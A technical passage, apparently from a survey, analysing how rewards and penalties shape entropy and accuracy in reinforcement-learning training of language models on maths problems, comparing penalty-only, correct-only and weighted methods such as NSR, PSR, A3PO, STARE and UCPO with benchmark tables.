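If the policy's samples at this position all received the same penalty, entropy would not change on average. Weighted by probability, penalising the likely token raises it by 0.6 × 0.134, and penalising the other two lowers it by 0.3 × 0.190 + 0.1 × 0.238. Both come to about 0.08. Luo and colleagues prove that these effects cancel for any distribution. Entropy changes on average only if some tokens lead to correct answers more often than others.

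Suppose the token with probability 0.6 leads to a correct answer and the other two lead to incorrect ones. Rewarding the correct answers and penalising the incorrect ones each lower entropy at an average rate of 0.081. If the 0.6 token is wrong and the other two are right, both updates raise entropy at that rate. The two updates have the same average direction on fresh rollouts, so whether entropy rises depends on whether the policy's most likely token is wrong. The large entropy differences that researchers report between reward-only and penalty-only training must come from something else, such as noise or reused batches.

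The cancellation also means that sampling likely tokens more often can't by itself lower entropy, because unlikely tokens have a larger effect each time they occur and the two differences balance exactly. This weakens a common account of entropy collapse, in which rewards mostly fall on tokens whose reinforcement lowers entropy because the policy samples likely tokens more often. Luo and colleagues make this point, as do Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The cancellation leaves only a correlation between a token's probability and the advantage it receives, which is also the residual term in Luo and colleagues' calculation.

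### Three arguments in favour of penalties

Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties correct a policy without damaging what it learned in pre-training. An incorrect answer consists largely of ordinary tokens, such as grammatical connectives, to which the policy gives a probability near 1. The penalty on each token is proportional to 1 − π_a, so the probabilities of these tokens hardly change. This holds even without the extra factor. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival 0.01, a full unit penalty lowers the first only to 0.9898. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) generalises this, showing that the expected size of a logit update shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain.

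However, the factor 1 − π_a depends only on the token's probability, so it reduces the penalty's effect on a confident mistake as much as on equally probable correct grammar. This protection weakens as the token's probability falls, because the same penalty moves the logit ten times as far at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.99. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on penalties alone, and it ended up producing garbled text. They attribute this to the steady movement of probability away from likely tokens.

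Another argument is that the freed probability follows the model's prior. The other logits rise in proportion to their probability, so likely alternatives gain more than unlikely ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a position where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. Penalising one of these tokens shifts most of the probability it loses to the others.

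Zhu and colleagues call this a soft reranking, but it also changes the ratios between the other tokens, which would stay the same if the freed probability were shared out in proportion to their current probabilities. In the example, penalising the 0.1 token increases the ratio between the other two from 2.0 to 2.7. This helps if the more likely token is correct, but if the 0.3 token is correct, the penalty has made it less likely.

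Finally, they argue that penalty-only training can't overfit to a prompt the policy always solves, because the penalties stop once the policy makes no mistakes on it. The penalties do stop, but GRPO also makes no update on a group in which every answer is correct. The policy also keeps changing on solved prompts, because updates from unsolved prompts change the shared weights. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that this safeguard may be insufficient and that some reward for correct answers may be necessary.

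### Penalties compared with an entropy bonus

A more direct way to keep a policy varied is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards high entropy at every position. Zhu and colleagues derive its effect on a logit:

∂H/∂z_v = −π_v(log π_v + H)

The bonus lowers the logits of tokens that are more probable than a typical sample and raises those of less probable ones. For the three tokens, before multiplying by the bonus's coefficient, the logit changes are

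| Update | 0.6 token | 0.3 token | 0.1 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the 0.6 token | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Penalty on the 0.1 token | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.23 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

A penalty on the 0.6 token boosts the middle token three times as much as the least likely one, whereas the bonus gives the larger boost to the least likely token. The bonus also applies regardless of correctness, so it lowers the probability of a likely token even when that token is right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bonus works against the model's knowledge and may make implausible tokens more likely.

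The entropy bonus does little to raise implausible tokens. Because of the factor π_v, a token with a probability of one in a million gets a logit boost of about 0.000013, before the coefficient shrinks it further. The better argument against the bonus is that it ignores the verifier. Penalties can't replace the bonus, though, because a penalty on an unlikely token pushes in nearly the opposite direction. All of Zhu and colleagues' training runs, including the penalty-only ones, had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001. The bonus was the same for every method, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but the penalty-only runs don't show what penalties do on their own.

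### Changing the weight of selected tokens

Tang and colleagues tested the predictions by changing the advantages of selected tokens during otherwise normal training. They picked the 20 percent of tokens with the highest or lowest probability, separately in correct and incorrect answers, and multiplied their advantages by 5 or by 0.2. YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on one kind of token at a time and discarded the updates from the others. They classed a token as likely or unlikely by whether its probability was above or below C, the sum of squared probabilities.

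| Tokens | Predicted entropy | Tang and colleagues: more weight | YSS and colleagues: trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, in correct answers | Falls | Falls faster | Falls; stable, but the reward soon levels off |
| Unlikely, in correct answers | Rises | Rises | Rises; collapse into random text |
| Likely, in incorrect answers | Rises | Rises | Rises; collapse into random text |
| Unlikely, in incorrect answers | Falls | Falls | Falls; early gains, then collapse into confident, repetitive text |

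The direction of the entropy change matches the prediction in all eight cases, even though the theory does not account for shared weights. Zhang and colleagues independently derived the same entropy formula and found that its predictions closely matched the change measured between consecutive training steps. They also found that a small fraction of tokens accounts for a large share of the total effect.

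Raising entropy did not by itself improve training, though. Each of the two kinds of update that raised it ruined the small model when used alone. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the updates that raise entropy, whatever their sign, and the reward got worse. When they kept only those that lower entropy, the reward improved early but the policy soon stopped exploring.

The effect of a penalty is less clear when tokens are sorted by the entropy of their position, because one uncertain position can produce both likely and unlikely tokens. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties slowed the fall in entropy when applied at uncertain positions and sped it up when applied at confident ones. They attribute the faster fall to the suppression of confident mistakes, but penalising a confidently chosen token should raise entropy. A likelier explanation is that incorrect answers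 contain disproportionately many low-probability mistakes at positions where the policy was otherwise confident, and penalising such a mistake makes the policy more confident.

He and colleagues tested how the same division affects accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens from incorrect answers, once at positions with above-average entropy and once at the others. The run on high-entropy positions converged about 1.5 times as fast and reached a higher average score on the 2024 AIME. Penalising mistakes appears to be more useful at positions where the policy had real alternatives.

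### A3PO

Tang and colleagues turned their findings into a method called A3PO. It strengthens the two kinds of update that raise entropy: rewards for unlikely tokens in correct answers and penalties on likely tokens in incorrect ones. For the least likely 20 percent of tokens in a correct answer and the most likely 20 percent in an incorrect one, the advantage becomes

A · max(2 − 0.005s, 1), where s is the training step

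These tokens start with double weight. The extra weight shrinks steadily to zero at step 200, and the remaining 100 steps are ordinary training. Tang and colleagues added this schedule because heavy penalties widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the rollout software and those computed by the training software, and such a gap can make training collapse.

They compared A3PO with GRPO, with Zhu and colleagues' weighting of λ = 0.1, and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that has a higher upper clipping limit and skips prompts whose answers all get the same grade. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, over three mathematics benchmarks, a set of science questions and a programming benchmark:

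| Model | GRPO | DAPO | λ weighting | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

A3PO builds on DAPO, so DAPO is the fairest comparison, and A3PO scores 3.3 to 4.6 points higher. The absolute scores are somewhat inflated because Tang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same five benchmarks.

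They also removed the parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the three mathematics benchmarks. DAPO alone averaged 48.3. Stronger rewards for unlikely tokens and stronger penalties on likely ones each raised this to 50.8 on its own, and adding both gave 53.2. Keeping the double weight throughout instead of using the schedule gave 51.8.

However, it is odd to penalise likely tokens more heavily, because many of them are steps that correct answers also contain, and the actual error in a failed solution may well be a less likely token. For this reason, *TTPO* (2026), which grades answers by majority vote instead of a verifier, targets less likely tokens. It ranks the tokens of a rejected answer by how improbable they were, with extra weight where the policy was otherwise certain, and penalises only the top-ranked half. According to the entropy formula, such penalties should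 narrow the policy, so penalising the tokens where the error probably lies conflicts with keeping the policy varied.

### STARE

STARE, the method Luo and colleagues built on their analysis, mostly avoids this conflict because its default version does not change the penalties. When the average entropy of the batch is below a target of 0.3, STARE takes the 10 percent of tokens with the highest surprisal in correct answers and multiplies their weight by 1.1. Otherwise it is plain GRPO. A two-sided version also multiplies the weight of the highest-surprisal tokens in incorrect answers by 0.9, which weakens the penalties that lower entropy.

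Luo and colleagues argue that a 10 percent change in the weights is enough to matter because the entropy effects of all the tokens in a batch nearly cancel, so a small change can reverse the sign of the total. Their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the entropy target switched off support this. A multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and 2.0 made it diverge. With the target switched on, every multiplier they tried between 1.05 and 1.5 brought entropy close to 0.3.

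The main comparison is with GRPO without the reference-model penalty and with DAPO's rule for skipping prompts. Over 5,000 steps on the same 7-billion-parameter model, this baseline's entropy fell almost to zero within the first 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME stopped improving at about the same point. With STARE, accuracy was still rising near the end. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was

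| Model | GRPO baseline | STARE | Two-sided STARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 56.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the change to correct answers. Softening the penalties adds between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

Luo and colleagues also tried strengthening the penalties on likely tokens, as A3PO does. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 37.1 to 39.6 percent, while the stronger rewards for unlikely tokens raised it to 44.2. On the 2025 AIME, the stronger penalties raised accuracy from 17.7 to 21.6 percent and the stronger rewards to 23.8. Tang and colleagues had found the two changes equally valuable, but they used a multiplier of 2 and 16 update steps per batch, while Luo and colleagues used 1.1 and one step. The published scores don't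 show which method is better either. Luo and colleagues report 43.9 percent for STARE on the 2024 AIME with Qwen3-8B-Base, against a published 37.8 for A3PO, but the GRPO baseline in their setup also beats A3PO's score, at 39.5.

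## Training on only the correct or only the incorrect answers

Rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones change a policy in the same way when averaged over enough fresh rollouts. Yet Zhu and colleagues got very different policies when they trained models on only one kind of answer. They call training on only the correct rollouts positive sample reinforcement (PSR) and training on only the incorrect ones negative sample reinforcement (NSR).

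### The PSR and NSR experiments

The main runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each batch contained 1,024 problems with eight rollouts apiece, and the trainer took four update steps on it. PSR gave each correct rollout a weight of +1 and ignored the incorrect ones, while NSR gave each incorrect rollout −1 and ignored the correct ones. Neither subtracted a baseline. Zhu and colleagues then drew 256 answers to each test problem from MATH and from two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The results, in percent, were

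| Method | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 4 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

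NSR raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points without rewarding correct answers, and finished 0.6 points behind GRPO. PSR was slightly worse than NSR at pass@1 and much worse at large k. It already trailed the base model with four attempts per problem, and with 256 it left 8.8 percent of the problems unsolved, against 3.1 percent for both the base model and NSR. However, PSR had the highest pass@1 in the table on the two competitions, so it may suit someone who will sample only one answer.

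NSR made single attempts more reliable and kept the base model's coverage, but it extended that coverage only on AIME 2025, by two problems out of 30. On MATH, NSR and the base model tie at k = 128 and k = 256, and on AMC23 both solve every problem at k = 256. These ties contradict Zhu and colleagues' description of NSR as improving on the base model at every k.

Comparing PSR with NSR is cleaner than comparing either with GRPO or PPO. Zhu and colleagues trained GRPO and PPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but left it out of PSR and NSR because they got better results without it. Some of NSR's lead over GRPO at large k could come from this difference or from GRPO's rescaled weights, rather than from dropping the correct answers.

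Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern as pass@k at large k. It stayed close to the base model's under NSR, fell quickly under PSR, and declined more gradually under GRPO and PPO. PSR also had the largest share of training problems with all eight rollouts correct.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write a long chain of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or skip it (non-thinking mode). Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode to see whether training would bring out an ability it already had. In thinking mode, the model solves 94.5 percent of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. NSR brought non-thinking mode to 94.0 percent, and GRPO to 93.9. PSR produced no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to PSR strengthening whatever the policy already does most often, even when the model can do better.

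Zhu and colleagues added a third model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper. Its abstract still states that NSR consistently improves on the base model. But according to a summary on the website Paper Notes, every reinforcement-learning method made Llama worse, and NSR did the least damage. The summary gives no figures for Llama. If it is accurate, the abstract's claim holds only for the two Qwen models, and penalising wrong answers helps only when the model already gives good alternatives a fair amount of probability.

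Even on the Qwen models, performance under NSR declined after hundreds of gradient steps. Adding back the rewards for correct answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this, so a little positive reinforcement seems to be enough to avoid the decline. Zhu and colleagues also suggest using NSR as a warm-up before ordinary training, which would keep the penalty-only phase short.

### A replication on three models

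In December 2025, Tang and colleagues repeated the one-sided runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They compared these runs with DAPO, which trains on both correct and incorrect answers. Qwen3-8B-Base is a general model straight from pre-training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is distilled, meaning its developers had already fine-tuned it on reasoning written by a stronger model.

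| Model | PSR | NSR | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rises | Reward rises; pass@32 similar to DAPO's | Reward rises most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward drops sharply, then recovers; the model guesses | Reward fluctuates; the text becomes garbled | Reward rises |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning gets worse | Reasoning gets worse | Reward rises |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only the correct answers (PSR) shortened the responses until the model gave a final answer with no working. The reward recovered, but this is misleading because lucky guesses earn the full reward. Accuracy fell on most of the AIME problems that Tang and colleagues used for validation. With training on only the incorrect answers (NSR), accuracy on most of those problems stayed below 10 percent.

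On the distilled model, PSR shortened the answers and NSR lengthened them. This difference may also explain Zhu and colleagues' result with Qwen3-4B, where the better behaviour was to reason for longer. Their loss reinforces the difference because it divides by length, as the original GRPO does, and this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much of the policy's wording was new by splitting each rollout into short word sequences and counting those that had never appeared in earlier rollouts. NSR produced the largest share of new sequences, followed by DAPO and then PSR. They interpret this as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but garbled text would also score highly. Better evidence for NSR comes from the distilled model, where NSR did worse than PSR on the training problems but better on the validation problems, although both runs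 damaged the model.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the only model in both studies, and the results on it mostly agree. In both, NSR improved the model and did at least as well as two-sided training when the model had many attempts. At k = 32, Tang and colleagues found that NSR tied with DAPO, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that it beat GRPO, but DAPO is a stronger baseline than GRPO.

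The two studies disagree mainly over how far the result extends to other models. Tang and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all three of their models, yet the outcome of NSR ranged from improvement to garbled text. The starting model probably explains that range, since differences in data or training length between the two studies can't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning in pre-training, so when a penalty moved probability away from one continuation, the likely alternatives were often sensible. This explanation fits the reported result for Llama, but not the result for the distilled model, which got worse even though it had also learned to reason at length. The length limit did differ between the models. Answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B could be at most 4,096 tokens long, while the two models that NSR damaged had a context of 16,384 tokens, which left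 more room for the text to become garbled.

The training data may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues consider MATH a simple dataset and trained on DAPO-Math. If DAPO-Math was harder for these models, NSR had more incorrect rollouts to penalise, so its total penalty was larger and lasted longer.

The runs also differed in how many updates they made. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 16 updates per batch. If a step means one batch, that is 4,800 updates, far more than the hundreds of gradient steps after which Zhu and colleagues saw NSR decline. By the sixteenth update on a batch, the rollouts are also more out of date than any in Zhu and colleagues' runs, which made four updates per batch. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) found that training on old rollouts works better with more emphasis on rewards than on penalties, whereas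 training on fresh rollouts can safely use both. Rerunning NSR on Qwen3-8B-Base with MATH and four updates per batch would show how much these differences matter.

### Why correct-only training narrows the policy

Both studies found that PSR makes entropy fall quickly. Lochab and colleagues offer part of the explanation. The training objective is indifferent to how probability is divided among the correct answers, and they show that ordinary training favours whichever correct solution is already ahead. For a simple softmax policy under GRPO, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is, per rollout,

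η · A₊ · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size and A₊ is the advantage of a correct answer. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, and an incorrect answer has the remaining 60. With mean-centred rewards A₊ is 0.6, so a step with η = 1 raises the log-ratio by 0.12, and the leading solution goes from 3.0 to 3.4 times as probable as the other. The gap then grows faster, because it depends on the difference between the two probabilities.

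Eventually the weaker solution hardly ever appears in a group. If its probability is 0.5 percent, only 4 percent of groups of eight contain it, so it is rarely rewarded. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the whole sequence with a toy policy that had three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated the probability on the output that started with the highest probability. When all three started equal, it concentrated the probability on whichever output was sampled more often by chance.

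Lochab and colleagues' argument explains why reinforcement learning in general tends to narrow a policy. It can't explain why PSR narrows it so much more than NSR, because on fresh rollouts the two have the same expected effect and so widen the gap equally.

Sampling noise on solved prompts is a likely reason for the difference. Suppose a policy always solves a prompt, half the time by method A and half the time by method B. Only 27 percent of groups of eight split evenly. If a group contains five A's and three B's, PSR gives all eight rollouts a weight of +1, and a step with η = 1 raises the probability of A to 56 percent. The next group will contain 4.5 A's on average, which matches the new probability, so the policy has no tendency to return to an even split. Instead, it drifts randomly from group to group. Because its steps shrink as one method becomes dominant, it spends much of its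 time with one method much more likely than the other.

GRPO and NSR don't have this problem, because they make no update when every answer in a group is correct. PSR keeps moving the policy at random on those prompts, and in Zhu and colleagues' runs it had more all-correct groups than any other method.

### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, published in May 2026, leaves the incorrect answers alone and changes how the reward is shared among the correct ones. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) maximises

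log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of correct answers, q is how the policy divides that probability among them, and u is an equal division. The KL term measures how far q is from u, and τ sets how strong the penalty is. For any positive τ, the best policy gives no probability to incorrect answers and equal probability to every correct one. Lochab and colleagues show that this policy is also the most robust in the worst case if some correct answers later stop working.

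UCPO keeps the total advantage of a group's correct rollouts unchanged but gives more of it to the less probable ones. It divides a share 1 − τ equally and the rest in inverse proportion to each rollout's current probability. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, GRPO gives each correct rollout +1.73. If one of them is four times as probable as the other and τ is 0.5, UCPO gives the more probable one +1.21 and the other +2.25. The six incorrect rollouts still get −0.58 each, so the positive and negative masses remain equal.

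The estimator doesn't quite match the theory. The collapse argument is about groups of solutions that share a strategy, while the weights depend on the probability of one exact text, so two wordings of the same proof count as different solutions. Small differences in token probability also compound over long answers. If each token of one 1,000-token answer is 1 percent less probable than the corresponding token of another, the whole answer is about 20,000 times less probable. As written, the formula would give the less probable answer almost the entire τ share.

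Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style problems and compared UCPO with GRPO and five methods designed to preserve variety. Average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were

| Model | GRPO, k = 1 | UCPO, k = 1 | GRPO, k = 64 | UCPO, k = 64 | Best other method, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
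| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO beat GRPO by 3.5 to 4.8 points at k = 64, but its pass@1 was two points lower on the smallest model and almost no lower on the others. At k = 64, it led the best of the other methods by less than a point in every case, but those methods had larger drops in pass@1. On the smallest model, for example, the closest competitor's pass@1 was 35.1 percent.

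Correct solutions also became more varied under UCPO. On average, the share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem was 0.182 under GRPO and 0.215 under UCPO. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154, which again shows that uncertainty over tokens is a poor measure of variety in solutions. Lochab and colleagues didn't apply their weighting to correct-only training, but their results show that a policy can keep more of its variety without heavier penalties on incorrect answers.

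### The case for correct-only training

Correct-only training was used earlier under the name rejection sampling. The model answers each problem several times, the trainer throws away the incorrect answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested one version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), against GRPO and PPO. They also tested RAFT++, which adds the importance ratio and clipping. RAFT++ has the same core loss as PSR, so their study also tests PSR.

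They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems and tuned the batch sizes and learning rate separately for each method. The scores below are percentages averaged over three benchmarks, with 16 answers to each problem.

| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
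| RAFT++ | Correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Both, from mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and within 0.8 on Llama, and it beat PPO on both. On Llama, REINFORCE, which adds unscaled penalties, scored below even plain RAFT, probably because a weak model produces mostly failures. At a solve rate of 13 percent, the negative mass is almost seven times the positive mass, and 57 percent of groups of four contain no correct answer. Xiong and colleagues add that a wrong final answer is a coarse reason to penalise a whole solution, and pushing the policy away from such solutions is less stable than imitating correct ones.

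These scores measure the average accuracy of single attempts, so they can't show the loss at large k that Zhu and colleagues found. They may also overstate the benefit of methods that narrow the policy. Xiong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where a policy with high entropy makes more random errors. The base Qwen model scored 41.3 percent on MATH in their test, compared with 63.2 percent in Zhu and colleagues' test at a temperature of 0.6. Differences in prompts and test problems may explain part of that gap, but part of every method's apparent gain probably comes from lower entropy alone.

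RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models, and the slowdown came when its entropy settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that incorrect answers are valuable mainly because they keep the policy exploring.

Clipping probably contributes to this loss of entropy. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a rewarded token at 1 percent stops gaining at 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can never reach the limit. Clipping therefore limits the updates that reward unlikely tokens and would raise entropy. In penalty-only training, clipping also affects unlikely tokens first, because their probabilities change fastest in relative terms. But penalties on unlikely tokens lower entropy, so clipping them helps preserve it.

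Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama by raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28. The results support it, since RAFT++ kept a steadier entropy and performed better late in training. Removing clipping altogether didn't help on Qwen, where RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. They attribute this to occasional very large ratios. At least some of the narrowing under correct-only training is therefore a side effect of the clipping rule, and trainers can reduce it without using incorrect answers.

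Xiong and colleagues also tested why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE. Starting from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 on Llama, they removed different groups from the training data. Removing the groups with no correct answers gave the largest gain in reward. Removing only the all-correct groups did little, but removing both kinds, a version they call Reinforce-Rej, made entropy more stable and raised the reward slightly further. Also normalising by the group's standard deviation added almost nothing, so they conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores groups whose answers all get the same grade.

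One of their results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives every rollout in a uniform group a weight of zero, so it should have helped as much as removing those groups. In their test, it did not improve the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point. Subtracting the mean also changes the weights within mixed groups, where a rare success gains weight relative to each failure. Either that change hurt this small model, or the differences between the runs were partly noise.

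## How much weight incorrect answers should get

Training only on penalties for incorrect answers kept the policy varied but damaged it after a few hundred gradient steps. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by adding back a small reward for correct answers. Training on both kinds of answer requires choosing how large the rewards should be relative to the penalties. Some researchers fix this ratio for the whole run, while others base it on how often the policy solves the prompt or adjust it during training.

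### Weighted-REINFORCE

Weighted-REINFORCE gives each incorrect answer a weight of −1 and each correct answer a weight of λ = 0.1. Zhu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the training problems from their one-sided runs. Pass@k, in percent, was

| Benchmark | Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
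| MATH | NSR | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| MATH | Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.3 | 19.4 | 28.4 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | NSR | 10.0 | 19.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Weighted-REINFORCE | 10.6 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | GRPO | 61.7 | 74.6 | 85.1 | 93.4 | 97.5 |
| AMC23 | NSR | 60.9 | 77.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
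| AMC23 | Weighted-REINFORCE | 62.0 | 77.0 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

At k = 1, Weighted-REINFORCE beats GRPO by 0.3 points on every benchmark. By k = 64, the lead grows to between 1.7 and 3.2 points, but NSR also beats GRPO by most of that margin. Adding the small reward for correct answers raises NSR's score by 0.6 to 1.1 points at k = 1. At k = 256, Weighted-REINFORCE solves one more AIME problem than NSR and one fewer AMC23 problem.

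These results don't show that rewards should be smaller than penalties. Showing that would require a comparison with λ = 1, which is ordinary REINFORCE, but the results table has neither that run nor one with any other value of λ. GRPO is a poor substitute because its runs differed in other ways too.

On fresh rollouts, λ leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, so it acts mainly through noise. The average squared weight, divided by the square of the expected step, is

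(λ²p + q) / (1 + λ)²

With λ = 1, this measure of noise is 0.25 at every solve rate. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.62 at a solve rate of 25 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. The two settings are equally noisy at a solve rate of about 70 percent. Small rewards therefore make training less noisy only on prompts that the policy solves most of the time. This fits the advice of Zhu and colleagues to use the method when the starting model is strong.

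Better evidence that a small reward helps comes from Qwen3-8B-Base. It produced garbled text when Tang and colleagues trained it on penalties alone, but scored slightly higher with Weighted-REINFORCE than with DAPO. Those scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether training stayed stable to the end.

### Scaling rewards and penalties separately

Tang and colleagues varied the balance more systematically on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied the advantages of either the correct or the incorrect answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the others unchanged. Giving correct answers more weight made the training reward rise faster, but answers became shorter and entropy fell. Giving incorrect answers more weight slowed progress on the training problems, lengthened answers and raised entropy.

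Only the ratio of rewards to penalties seemed to matter. Doubling the rewards produced much the same curves as halving the penalties, although all the weights were twice as large in the first run. The optimiser, a version of Adam, would explain this because it mostly cancels the overall scale of the weights. The eight modified runs therefore tested four ratios, each twice.

Accuracy on the validation problems was highest when the ratio of rewards to penalties was 0.5. Tang and colleagues published their comparison of ratios as curves for a single model, without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how much better 0.5 was than 1.

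This ratio is not comparable with λ = 0.1. Group-normalised advantages have equal positive and negative masses, so a ratio of 0.5 gives every prompt twice as much negative mass as positive. Under Weighted-REINFORCE, the ratio of positive to negative mass is λp/q, which varies with the solve rate p. It is 0.1 at a solve rate of 50 percent and reaches 0.5 only at 83 percent. Weighted-REINFORCE therefore penalises failures on hard prompts far more heavily than the best setting in the sweep does.

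Heavier penalties also widen the gap between the rollout software's token probabilities and the training software's, which the accuracy curves don't show directly. Tang and colleagues phased out the extra weights in A3PO because of this problem. A ratio that works for 300 steps may therefore not be safe for a longer run.

### Weights that depend on the solve rate

Gu and colleagues proposed in April 2026 to set the two sides by separate formulas. In a group with solve rate p, their AsymGRPO gives

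- each correct answer the weight ((1 − p)/p)^β₊
- each incorrect answer the weight −(p/(1 − p))^β₋

Exponents of 0 give REINFORCE with weights of +1 and −1, and exponents of 0.5 give GRPO. The best setting they found was β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.4. In a group of eight, the weights are

| Correct out of 8 | Correct, β₊ = 0 | Correct, β₊ = 0.5 | Correct, β₊ = 0.9 | Incorrect, β₋ = 0 | Incorrect, β₋ = 0.4 | Incorrect, β₋ = 0.5 |
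|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +2.65 | +5.76 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.69 | −1.00 | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.37 | −1.00 | −1.55 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +1.00 | +0.38 | +0.17 | −1.00 | −2.18 | −2.65 |

A larger β₊ moves reward from easy prompts to hard ones, and a larger β₋ moves penalties from hard prompts to easy ones. Gu and colleagues show that the positive mass peaks at a solve rate of 1 − β₊ and the negative mass at β₋. With their best setting, rewards have the most influence on prompts the policy solves 10 percent of the time, and penalties on prompts it solves 40 percent of the time.

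The exponents also determine which side dominates, because the positive mass divided by the negative mass is

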